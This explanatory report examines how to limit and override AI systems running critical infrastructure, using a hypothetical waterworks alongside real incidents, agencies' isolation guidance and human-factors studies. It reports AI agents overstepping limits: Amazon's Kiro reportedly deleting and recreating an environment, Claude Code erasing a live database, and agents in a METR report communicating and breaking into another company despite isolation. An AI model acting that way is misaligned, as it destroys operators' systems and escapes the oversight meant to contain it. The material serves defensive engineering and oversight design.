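The plant nominally had two layers of protection, but attackers could get through both by the same path. The FBI's main recommendation is to keep safety systems on isolated networks, with a one-way gateway if other systems need their data. It also advises operators to lock the controllers in cabinets and never to connect the computers that program them to any other network. The controllers have a physical key switch, and the FBI recommends an alarm whenever someone leaves it in the "PROGRAM" position. Testers who control the rest of the OT network but fail to change the safety program would provide evidence that the safeguard works under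 attack, whereas a photograph of the key in the right position shows only that the safeguard exists.

Schneider fixed the weakness in June 2018, but the FBI warned almost four years later that older versions were still in use.

### Narrow permissions for software agents

The main limit on an agent that manages servers, files and accounts is what its own account permits, because there is no single physical quantity for an engineer to cap. An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows why those permissions matter.

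The cause of the December 2025 outage is disputed. According to a Financial Times report summarised by GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon responded that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the event was brief and affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions.

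They also disagree about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company. In March, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a later series of outages at Amazon. Internal documents first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in the outages, but that reference disappeared before staff met to discuss them. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

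The Financial Times' sources are anonymous, and Amazon sells agents of this kind, so neither account settles who was to blame. For an operator, this hardly matters, because narrower permissions would have helped whether the cause was a role with excessive permissions, as Amazon says, or an agent that made a bad decision and had the permissions to carry it out, as the sources say. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

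Nolan also describes a smaller case whose facts are undisputed. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete and erased the live system, including a database with years of course material. He recovered the data with help from AWS support. He later wrote that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent both make and carry out the changes.

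Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for an AI system with deliberately limited authority, connections and potential for harm. Their list of measures includes narrow permissions, controlled access to tools, a way to undo changes and human approval for some actions. For the waterworks' AI, the permissions could be:

- **Read** all sensor readings and past data.
- **Write** a dose set point between 0.5 and 3 milligrams per litre, at most once every five minutes, and the pump schedule.
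- **Never change** PLC programs, alarm settings, accounts, backups or these permissions.

The control server has to enforce this list, because an instruction in the agent's prompt or a setting on the AI server gives no protection once an attacker controls the AI server. With the list enforced on the control server, someone who steals the AI's password can also take only the few actions it permits. The float switch is still needed, because a day of pump schedules can empty the tower even if each one is within the rules.

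Some agents need more freedom than a list like this allows. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate that judges each change an agent tries to make to cloud infrastructure before it takes effect. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but its judgement of whether a change is sensible is only probabilistic, so an attacker who can keep trying may find a harmful change that passes. *ADMITBench* (2026) similarly tests language models that advise industrial staff by having the model propose an action and an independent evaluator decide whether it is admissible. Its developers point out that the benchmark does not inherit the formal guarantees of runtime assurance, so a good score doesn't prove that a plant is protected.

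### What limits have cost in practice

Google published an early example of limits on an AI that runs equipment by itself. Its data-centre staff had received cooling recommendations from an AI system since 2016, but found them too much work to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, cloud software took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the one that used the least energy within its safety constraints. A control system at the data centre checked the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

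The local check was one of eight safety mechanisms. Others included discarding actions in which the AI had low confidence, switching automatically to a neutral state if the AI broke a constraint, and returning to ordinary rules when staff switched the AI off. An attacker who took over the cloud software could turn off the confidence test, but the local check would still work if the local system stayed intact.

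Google limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller energy savings. Savings relative to past performance still rose from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao don't say how much more energy a wider range would have saved, and they report no attempt to defeat the safety mechanisms.

Google and its AI company DeepMind later tried a similar method outside their own data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests on a university's cooling plant and on a building with shops, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of earlier actions. The team alternated daily between the AI and a rule-based controller from Trane, its building-systems partner. Under the AI, cooling used about 9% less energy at one site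 and 13% less at the other. These savings are not comparable with Google's 30%, which had a different baseline.

The software considered 100,000 possible actions at a time, subject to two kinds of limit. Limits on settings, such as a permitted range for a temperature set point, were certain to hold because the software never considered a setting outside them. Limits on future sensor readings held only if the model predicted those readings correctly. The team retrained the model every day on data that included the latest readings, so someone who could falsify those readings could make the second kind of limit less reliable. As at Google, a local system checked each action before it reached the equipment.

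*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) fairly describes this work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The experiments measured savings, not resistance to attack.

Runtime assurance can cause needless switching because nobody can calculate the recoverable set R exactly for a complicated plant. If engineers overestimate R, the plant is unsafe, but if they underestimate it, the monitor takes control away from an AI that was operating safely. Safety filters have a related problem near the limit, where small fluctuations can turn the correction on and off rapidly. Jäger and colleagues warn that this "chattering" wears out actuators, the parts that move equipment.

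Their remedy for premature switching is to calculate recoverable sets for many conditions in advance, then use the ones that fit current conditions. At the waterworks, assuming a delay of 15 minutes, a monitor that has to be safe at any flow must switch at 3.5 milligrams per litre. If it measures the flow at 80 cubic metres an hour, it can wait until 3.69. But relying on a flow meter gives the attacker another sensor to falsify. The gain is too small to justify that risk here, although it could be much larger in a faster or more complicated plant.

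The waterworks' physical limits also have drawbacks. The float switch cuts the amount of water that the AI can draw from the tower by day and replace at night, when electricity is cheap, from 1,600 cubic metres to 800. The smaller dosing pump is adequate on an ordinary day, but after a storm, dirty water may need more chlorine than the pump can supply. The operator could keep the larger pump for those days, disconnected from the network and started only by a hand switch on the pump itself.

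## How can a failure be stopped from spreading?

A smaller dosing pump protects the water in the waterworks' tank, but not the control server, the office network or the other plants that buy the same AI. An intruder who can't poison the water may still use the AI server to reach other machines, and a faulty update can reach many operators at once. A failure can spread only through a route, such as a shared network, a login, a supplier or a physical dependence. Operators can close a route in advance if they know it exists.

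### Routes between systems

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, one attacker struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's three national incident-response teams, describes weaknesses that the farms shared. Every farm had a combined firewall and remote-access gateway that was reachable from the internet and required only a password to log in. Companies in this industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given the attacker access to several.

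At the large heat plant, the attacker obtained powerful accounts in the identity service, which decides who may log in to which machine. These accounts let the attacker move freely through the company's network. The attacker then used the service's normal function for distributing settings to send data-destroying software to many machines at once. Security software on those machines blocked it, and the plant kept supplying heat.

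The farms also kept generating, although the attacker had wrecked the controllers the grid company used to monitor and command them. This is good evidence that a site can keep running locally after it loses communications. It is weaker evidence that the farms could have resisted an attempt to stop them, because CERT Polska judged that the attacker had enough access to disrupt generation. Even losing all 30 farms would not have made the Polish grid unstable at the time.

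A second heat plant, which serves 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack route that the team believes had never been seen in a real attack before. The attacker started at a wind farm, where a mobile router connected the farm to the grid company over a private mobile network that only approved SIM cards can join. The grid company communicated with the farm's controller only through a simple serial protocol, which makes it harder for an intruder at a farm to reach the company. But the company had set no rules for the router's management page, and any device on the private network could connect to any other. The attacker searched the network and found a PLC at the heat plant that still had its default password. Through the PLC, the attacker reached the plant's OT and stopped a steam turbine and a water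 treatment system. Staff restored both quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

An update can spread a failure between organisations that share only a supplier. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a new data file to Windows machines running its software. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required the software to examine a 21st input when only 20 existed. Trying to read the missing value crashed the machines. The file was available for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate of about 8.5 million affected machines. That was under 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes caused major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

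CrowdStrike has since begun to release such files in stages and let customers choose when to install them. Security software is still worth keeping, since software of this type saved the large Polish heat plant. But an operator could delay each update on its backup machines until the main ones have run it for a few days.

Services also depend on each other physically. The waterworks' pumps need electricity, and in a power cut its customers have only the water in the tower. AI can also link plants that no network connects. For example, 40 waterworks with the same optimiser and the same electricity price might all start their pumps in the same minute, and demand on the grid would jump.

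Thapa and colleagues describe a longer chain, in which a poisoned demand forecast leads to wrong instructions for power stations, protective equipment then disconnects lines, and several systems suffer outages. They argue that staff often have hours to respond to a physical failure, but a failure that passes between automated systems may spread as fast as the software runs. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that direct evidence of AI-driven cascades is sparse. Only 23 of the 226 sources they analysed dealt with failures spreading between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence, though these counts don't measure how often cascades happen.

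The Polish attacker moved through passwords, routers and controllers, and CrowdStrike's faulty file was separate from its AI models. The case for containing AI failures therefore rests mostly on failures of ordinary software, though an AI's mistakes could spread by the same routes.

### Why two safeguards can fail together

A common-cause failure is one fault or compromise that disables several supposedly separate systems at once. Suppose the waterworks has two safeguards against excess chlorine: a PLC rule that stops the dosing pump at a high reading, and an alarm that prompts staff to stop it by hand. Each fails once in 100 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the plant needs the safeguard. If the failures were independent, both safeguards would fail on the same demand with probability

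1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

But both use the same chlorine sensor. Suppose the sensor accounts for one in ten of each safeguard's failures. It then fails once in 1,000 demands and disables both. Each safeguard also fails for reasons of its own in about 9 of every 1,000 demands. The probability that both fail is now

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108

or about once in 925 demands, nearly eleven times as often as the first calculation suggested. A better PLC or a louder alarm would barely help. Even if neither ever failed for reasons of its own, the pair would still fail once in 1,000 demands because of the sensor.

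The 1 in 925 and 1 in 10,000 figures apply only if the sensor fails by chance. If an attacker falsifies its readings, both safeguards fail every time.

An operator that claims two layers of protection should therefore list what the layers share, including sensors, power supplies, network switches, logins and suppliers. Layers can also share an assumption. CrowdStrike had tested its new feature in several ways, but the tests accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. The program that checked each file before release was designed on the assumption that the input existed. The faulty file would also have passed more tests of the same kind.

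### Preparing to cut the connections

An operator that can't be sure of keeping intruders out of every connected system needs a way to disconnect the most important ones. Isolation means cutting vital systems off from all other networks while the service keeps running. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (July 2026) is a guide to doing this. The word "must" in the guide describes good practice, not a legal requirement. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems* lists Canadian, New Zealand, British and US agencies as partners.

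The work starts with a list of vital systems, the smallest set that can deliver the service. At the waterworks, these are the pumps, their PLCs and sensors, and the control server with its display. The operator then decides whether the AI belongs on the list. If the plant can run safely for weeks at a fixed dose, the AI isn't vital and staff can cut it off. Otherwise, the AI and everything it needs must be inside the boundary around the vital systems.

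The operator also identifies its critical customers, such as military sites and other essential services, and sets a delivery target based on their needs. Suppose the town's hospital and fire station together need 20 of the usual 80 cubic metres an hour. The tower's 15-hour reserve would last those two customers 60 hours if staff could close the valves to everyone else.

Next, the operator groups its machines by how critical and how exposed they are, and maps every connection between the critical ones and anything else. The agencies' list includes office systems, suppliers' remote access, the internet, cloud services and neighbouring utilities, as well as the lines that carry the traffic, such as mobile, radio and satellite links. For each connection, the operator records who owns it, what information it carries and how soon the plant would need it back. At the second Polish heat plant, a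 complete map would have included the SIM card in a PLC.

Some operators are far from having such a map. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment should not have been on the internet, had a default password or no password, and was on the same network as office machines.

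Vital systems can be isolated if they are physically separate, meaning that they share no switches, routers, servers or other active equipment with the rest of the organisation. Many plants instead use virtual networks, in which software settings divide one set of equipment into several networks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider these "minimally effective" and accept them only as an interim measure. The Polish farms often had virtual networks, but the attacker had administrator rights on the firewall and could have opened all of them.

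The operator also has to remove hidden dependencies. The waterworks' control server might check passwords with the office identity service, get the time from the internet and store its backups on an office machine. Unless the plant has its own version of each service it needs, isolating it could cause the outage that isolation is meant to prevent.

Utilities with distant sites may have to use a telephone company's lines. The agencies advise them to treat such lines as potentially hostile and to encrypt the traffic with a dedicated device rather than the encryption built into plant equipment. CERT Polska similarly concluded that an operator that can't check how a private mobile network is configured should trust it no more than the internet.

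### Five steps and their triggers

The guide illustrates a graduated plan with a fictitious electricity company that cuts its connections in five steps. The early steps cause little disruption and operators can take them in response to a warning, while the last step isolates the plant. The agencies want operators to decide in advance what triggers each step. The triggers and effects below are invented for the waterworks.

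| Step | Possible trigger | Effect at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop remote workers' access to OT | A government warning about attacks on the plant's type of PLC | Engineers cannot log in from home |
| 2. Stop remote access to OT from computers on site | An intruder takes over an office account | Staff must go to the control room to change settings |
| 3. Cut all links between OT and other networks | An intruder reaches an office server, or a supplier reports a break-in | Office reports and online supplier support stop |
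| 4. Cut lower-priority links to other operators' OT | A neighbouring utility finds an intruder in its plant | The exchange of flow data with the next waterworks stops |
| 5. Isolate OT and vital systems completely | An unexplained change to a PLC program | The plant runs alone |

A trigger that requires proof of an attack may come too late. The attacker was exploring the second Polish heat plant's network more than a week before the shutdown. When the turbine stopped, the company blamed contractors working on site, and the incident was investigated only because CERT Polska knew about the other attacks. A trigger based on any unexplained change would have been better that morning than one that required a confirmed attack.

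Isolation also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. After step 5, an attacker who had taken over the waterworks' AI server could no longer direct it from outside, but a program they had left on it could still send harmful set points. The waterworks therefore needs another isolation point between the AI server and the control server. This could be as simple as a labelled cable that staff can unplug.

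The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may miss dependencies. For example, staff at the waterworks might disconnect the office network one month and a supplier's cloud service the next. Both tests would succeed because the control server can check passwords through either connection. Staff would discover that nobody can log in only when they disconnected both at once. The agencies also advise keeping a paper copy of the plan, in case staff can't reach the electronic one after disconnecting.

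### When a vendor hosts the AI

If the vendor runs the waterworks' AI in its own cloud instead of on a server in the plant, step 3 would cut the AI's connection to the plant. But the AI can change the dose, which gives it more power over the plant than many remote workers have. The waterworks therefore has good reason to withdraw the AI's permission to send commands at step 1 and let it read data until step 3.

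Once the link is down, the PLC receives no new set points and holds the last one. If that was 0.5 milligrams per litre, the lowest dose the AI may set, the chlorine in the tank would fall towards half its normal level and stay there. The PLC program should therefore return to the normal 80 grams an hour if no set point arrives for, say, 15 minutes. The float switch would still start the tower's pumps when the water got low.

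Isolating the waterworks may cut off other services along with the AI. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify Rewrites the Disconnection Playbook for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) points out that cloud-based security monitoring and managed backups are outside the isolation boundary. If the waterworks relied on them, it would lose part of its monitoring just when it suspected an attack.

The outage could be long. In advice quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict telecommunications, internet and vendor connections "will be unreliable" and that attackers will have some access to OT. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that CISA wants operators to plan for weeks or months of isolation, so staff need a way to run the plant without the AI for that long. A vendor's promise of 99.9%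 availability, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, is not evidence that the plant could keep running through such an outage.

A copy of the model on a server in the plant would keep working after the cut if it didn't need to contact the vendor to check a licence or password. But the operator would have to maintain that server, and any tampering with the model before the cut would remain inside the boundary.

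### One-way and two-way links

A data diode is a device that lets data pass in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other, so nothing can travel back. If the waterworks installed an outward-facing diode on its link to the vendor's cloud, the AI would still receive readings but could not send commands to the plant. It could show its recommendations on an office screen, and staff could enter the ones they accepted. This would reduce the AI's authority from acting by itself to advising.

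A firewall that permits only reading gives weaker protection than a data diode, though the two may look equivalent on a diagram. A request for data and the reply travel in opposite directions, so the firewall's link has to be two-way, and the restriction lasts only as long as nobody changes the firewall's rules. The Polish attacker had the rights to change them. A correctly installed diode carries data in only one direction, even if an attacker has stolen passwords.

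Even with an outward diode, someone who broke into the vendor's cloud could study the plant's readings or send staff bad advice. An inward diode, perhaps used to bring in weather forecasts, would keep the readings private but could let harmful data in.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners think data diodes may allow some data to flow during a long isolation, with more assurance than an ordinary gateway provides. They advise operators to get specialist help because a badly installed diode can disrupt the plant. Much software waits for a reply before it sends more data, and a diode blocks that reply.

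### Checking the isolation and managing its risks

Staff can believe that a system is isolated when it isn't. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another and broken into another company in July.

The agencies advise operators to check the isolation at the start and throughout. Staff inspect routing tables, which tell network devices where to send traffic, for any path between vital systems and the rest. Monitoring tools regularly try to connect across the boundary from both sides and alert staff if an attempt succeeds. At the waterworks, these attempts should include any mobile routers, since checking only the office firewall would miss a route like the one in Poland. Successful checks show that the known paths are closed. To show that the isolation works under attack, testers must also start inside and look for unlisted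 paths. CERT Polska recommends including private mobile networks in such tests.

The guide gives its own list of the risks of isolation:

- Systems miss security updates.
- Isolation brings "reduced external visibility", for example when an outside monitoring service no longer receives the plant's records.
- Infected USB sticks and other removable media become a greater risk, because staff need them to carry data in and out. The machines that scan this media for malicious code may also miss updates.

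The missing updates matter most when the waterworks reconnects, because attackers may by then know of flaws it has not fixed. The waterworks should install the updates first, then restore its links, and only then allow the AI to send commands.

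## Can people override the AI in time?

Unplugging the cable between the waterworks' AI server and its control server disconnects the AI from the plant, but someone has to do it soon enough. An override requires six steps, and it fails if any one of them fails. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand that the AI is the cause and decide to take over. They then have to find a working command path, meaning a screen, panel or switch that still moves the equipment, use it, and confirm that the plant has responded.

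All six together must also be quick enough. Thapa and colleagues include "detection-to-containment latency" among their five criteria for judging AI in critical infrastructure. Detection-to-containment time, as used here, runs from the first harmful command, not the first alarm, until staff have confirmed that the unsafe behaviour is bounded. At the waterworks, this must be less than the time to harm, which is about two hours with the original dosing pump at full output. An operator that has fitted the smaller pump doesn't face this deadline for chlorine.

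### Approval, veto and emergency stop

Staff can intervene by approving or refusing each action before the AI takes it, by vetoing actions the AI is taking on its own, or by pressing an emergency stop, which immediately halts a machine no matter who or what is controlling it.

An approval step and a veto differ most when staff don't respond. If they are asleep, busy or cut off, an approval step leaves the plant at its last setting, while a veto lets the AI's command go ahead. An attacker who can block messages would therefore much prefer a veto.

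Sharma and Pursiainen want approval for restoring or reconfiguring a service, where a mistake could do major harm, and a veto for steady operation and predictive maintenance. Requiring approval for everything would be impractical at the waterworks. An AI that sends a new dose every five minutes sends 288 a day, and reviewing each for two minutes would take 9.6 hours. The operator could instead let the AI make small changes under supervision and require approval for any dose outside, say, 0.8 to 1.2 milligrams per litre.

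An emergency stop suits a machine that is harmless when still, such as a saw, but water treatment has to keep running. If staff stop the chlorine pump, the chlorine concentration in the tank halves in about 3.5 hours and the water loses protection against germs. If they stop the pumps that fill the tower, customers have only the water already in it. A power grid tolerates interruption even less, because generation has to match demand from moment to moment.

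Staff therefore need a way to stop the AI without stopping the process. That requires a fallback, the non-AI automation or manual procedure that takes over when the AI is removed. At the waterworks, the fallback is the PLC program that doses a fixed 80 grams an hour. The PLC waits 15 minutes after the last set point before it returns to the normal dose, so if staff only pull out the cable, the pump stays at full output during that time. They should set the dose at the PLC's own panel before unplugging it from the AI.

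### The waterworks' time budget

Suppose the AI server commands full dose while the chlorine sensor still reads accurately. Staff notice the rise after 20 minutes and take another 15 to find the cause and decide what to do. An engineer at home then needs 30 minutes to get a secure connection, or 60 to drive to the plant.

| | Remote access | Drive to the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 20 min | 20 min |
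| Understand and decide | 15 min | 15 min |
| Reach a working command path | 30 min | 60 min |
| Act | 5 min | 5 min |
| **Total** | **70 min** | **100 min** |
| Time left before the limit | about 50 min | about 20 min |
| Chlorine when staff act | 2.9 mg/l | 3.6 mg/l |

The time left has to cover mistakes and the final step, confirming that the override worked. Confirmation is hard because a tank that took an hour to go wrong takes hours to recover. If staff restore the normal dose when chlorine is at 2.9 milligrams per litre, the concentration falls by only about 0.06 in the next ten minutes, a change many sensors would hardly show. Staff will learn more by checking the pump itself or a flow meter on the chlorine line.

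If the plant has no continuous chlorine sensor and relies on a laboratory sample every four hours, an attacker who starts just after one sample has almost four hours until the next. By then the water contains about 6 milligrams of chlorine per litre and has been over the limit for two hours, so the override fails however fast the staff are. If the problem instead began at a random time, staff with remote access would still need 50 minutes after the sample, so they would be in time only if the sample fell within the first 70 minutes. The chance of that is 70 in 240, or 29%, before allowing any time for the laboratory work.

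The time available to override the AI is different for each hazard. If the attacker stops the tower's pumps when it holds its 1,200-cubic-metre reserve, staff have 15 hours, several times as long as the same engineer needs to drive to the plant. An operator who reports a single "override time" for a whole plant has probably measured it against the easiest hazard.

### Do people catch wrong advice?

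The 20 minutes for noticing and the 15 for understanding are guesses until someone times real staff. Control-room experiments suggest that AI can shorten both, at least when the fault is simple. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people run a simulated formaldehyde plant and analysed results from 87. Most were master's students in chemical engineering. One group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures, a second had alarms sorted by priority, a third also had procedures on screen, and a fourth had these plus an AI that detected the fault early and listed the steps to fix it.

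In the two simpler cases, a broken pressure controller and a failed nitrogen supply, the group with the AI reacted and recovered significantly faster than the group with the same tools but no AI. The third case was a cooling failure that set off a flood of alarms. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, the time a colleague in the field was expected to need to repair the cooling. The AI made no significant difference to the error rate in this case, although sorting the alarms by priority had reduced it. With only 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. But an attack on a plant will probably look more like the alarm flood than like a single failed valve, so the good results on simple faults are a poor basis for deciding how much time operators need to respond to an attack.

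Amazu and colleagues varied how much support each group had, but not whether that support was correct. The clearest numbers on wrong advice come from medicine and concern automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

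Intensive-care doctors did much better in a simulation reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). Each of 38 doctors examined six simulated patients with sepsis and chose doses of two treatments. They then saw an AI's recommended doses and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give them automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Including cases in which they asked a senior colleague for help raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%.

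Several differences could explain the gap. The doctors committed to a dose before they saw the AI's, they had no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were extreme. An attacker wouldn't choose an extreme dose if a plausible one worked, so the radiologists' results are probably the better guide to a careful attack. The doctors' results show more about what a well-designed procedure can achieve against crude errors. Control-room staff can easily copy one part of that procedure by writing down the action they expect before the screen shows the AI's recommendation.

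Some researchers suspect that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the AI. That is a fair criticism of those studies, but the radiologists showed automation bias even though they were experts reading mammograms, so expertise alone does not prevent it.

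The effort needed to override an AI also affects whether people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. A control-room screen would create the same incentive if accepting a command took one click but refusing it required a written reason. An infrastructure operator that wants written reasons should require them for both accepting and refusing.

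### Whether explanations help

It seems natural that staff would catch more bad advice if the AI explained itself. The experiments give this idea little support.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that had assessed photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice. Others also saw the AI's conclusion from each source, a written explanation, or both. The team chose cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right.

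Participants still treated agreement between the two assessments as proof. When they could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. Written explanations made people more accurate overall, but also by getting them to follow the advice more often. When an AI is right three times out of four, following it more often can raise people's average accuracy even as they become worse at stopping its errors. The relevant measure for an operator under attack is how staff respond to the few commands that an intruder has chosen, not their average accuracy.

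Eye-tracking data from half of the intensive-care doctors also suggests that the explanations weren't what made them refuse unsafe recommendations. The doctors looked 37% more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look more at the explanations or return to the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong.

There is some evidence on the other side. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which people relied less on wrong answers in particular when a single explanation contradicted itself. They also cite work suggesting that people rely on advice more sensibly when they can verify it themselves. An intruder who controls the AI server also writes its explanations, so at the waterworks, "the water is cloudier than usual" is useful to staff only if they can check it on an instrument that the server can't alter.

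### Losing track and losing practice

The more a system does by itself, the less its supervisors may know about what it is doing. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested this with 204 students in simulated air traffic control in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. For half of the students, the automation only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and the student decided whether to move one. For the other half, the automation moved the aircraft itself. In both versions it dealt with 24 of 30 conflicts, and the student had to catch the other six.

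Students whose automation acted by itself were slower to resolve the conflicts it missed. In both groups, students caught fewer of these conflicts when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual. A plant's AI would hopefully fail far less often than one time in five, so its supervisors would be less alert to failures than students who met two in every half-hour session.

Trust in automation doesn't reliably indicate how well people will catch its failures. Students caught more of the conflicts the automation missed when they trusted it more than they usually did, but the same research group had earlier found that rising trust slowed people down. A survey of staff confidence in the AI is therefore little use as evidence that they can override it in time.

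*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, a 2024 study with a simulated plant, found a similar trade-off in control rooms. AI support improved performance and reduced mental workload, but staff who came to depend on its guidance could end up understanding less of what the plant was doing. An organization that measures only speed would miss this problem until the AI was wrong.

Switching off a faulty AI doesn't necessarily remove its influence either. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which participants classified images by their mix of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. People using the AI misclassified about a third of those images, whether or not they had been told it could make mistakes (32% with the warning, 35% without), compared with 4% for people working alone. After the AI was removed, people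 who had used it without a warning still got 24% wrong, while those who had been warned got 15% wrong and those who had never had the AI got 6% wrong. An on-screen warning seems worth having, mainly to help people recover from the AI's errors once it is off.

Evidence for the loss of manual skill is thinner. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the better a system works, the less prepared its human supervisors are when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this irony now applies to AI agents, and cite studies of skill loss and weaker critical thinking after sustained use of AI. Those studies include essay writers and programmers, whose work is very different from running pumps. It is still unclear how quickly a water engineer forgets how to set a dose by hand, but an operator can find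 out at its own plant by having each shift occasionally work without the AI and recording how long the manual work takes.

### Attacks on the override itself

So far the staff have had honest screens and working controls. An attacker who knows that people may intervene can go after those first.

The best-known example, which did not involve AI, is the attack of 23 December 2015 that cut power to about 225,000 customers of three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine. The attackers took over the computers that staff used to run the grid and used them to open circuit breakers. Staff watched the pointer move across their own screens and could not get control back. The attackers also damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so staff could not have closed the breakers remotely even if they had regained control of their computers. They also flooded a call centre with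 calls so that customers couldn't report the outage. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

The Ukrainian staff noticed the attack almost immediately and had no trouble deciding what to do. They lost the fourth step, a working command path, but recovered because crews could operate the breakers by hand, without any computer. A company whose breakers had no hand control, or whose crews had never used it, would have taken much longer to recover.

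The waterworks could lose its remote connection in the same way. If the engineer spends 30 minutes trying to log in and then drives for 60, the override takes 130 minutes, and by then the water has passed the limit. A better plan is to send someone as soon as staff notice the rise, while colleagues look for the cause. The driver then acts after 85 minutes, with about 35 to spare, and nobody has to know in advance whether the connection works.

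Altered displays are worse, because staff who see false data may never start the override. On 7 April 2026, the FBI and six other US government bodies warned that attackers had been disrupting programmable logic controllers in water, energy and local government since at least March (*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The attackers changed the controllers' program files and the data on control-room displays. A few victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

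The FBI and its partners added in July that the attackers' changes had disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a process could become unsafe without any warning to staff. At one victim, the attackers left the plant's everyday operating program in place but added instructions that overrode its safety limits, so the plant could look normal from the control room.

False displays also spoil the last step. Staff who restore the normal dose may see the right number on the screen while the pump continues at full output. The waterworks therefore needs at least one reading and one control that no PLC can alter. The reading could be a hand-held chlorine test at the tank outlet, and the control a switch in the dosing pump's power supply. Stopping the pump is acceptable for an hour or two, since the tank holds plenty of chlorine by then. (How staff can know that a display is false, and how far they can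 rely on their alarms, is a matter of monitoring.)

The FBI also advises staff to check a controller's program before turning its key switch to "run". That position blocks remote changes, so if an attacker has already altered the program, staff would be unable to fix it remotely.

### Many requests and few people

An override that works for one machine can fail when a thousand need it in the same hour. On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and Waymo driverless taxis stopped and blocked traffic.

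Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask for a confirmation check before they cross. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they worked in smaller outages. That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. A spike in requests created a backlog, and in some cases the late answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo then suspended the service in the area and told its cars to pull over.

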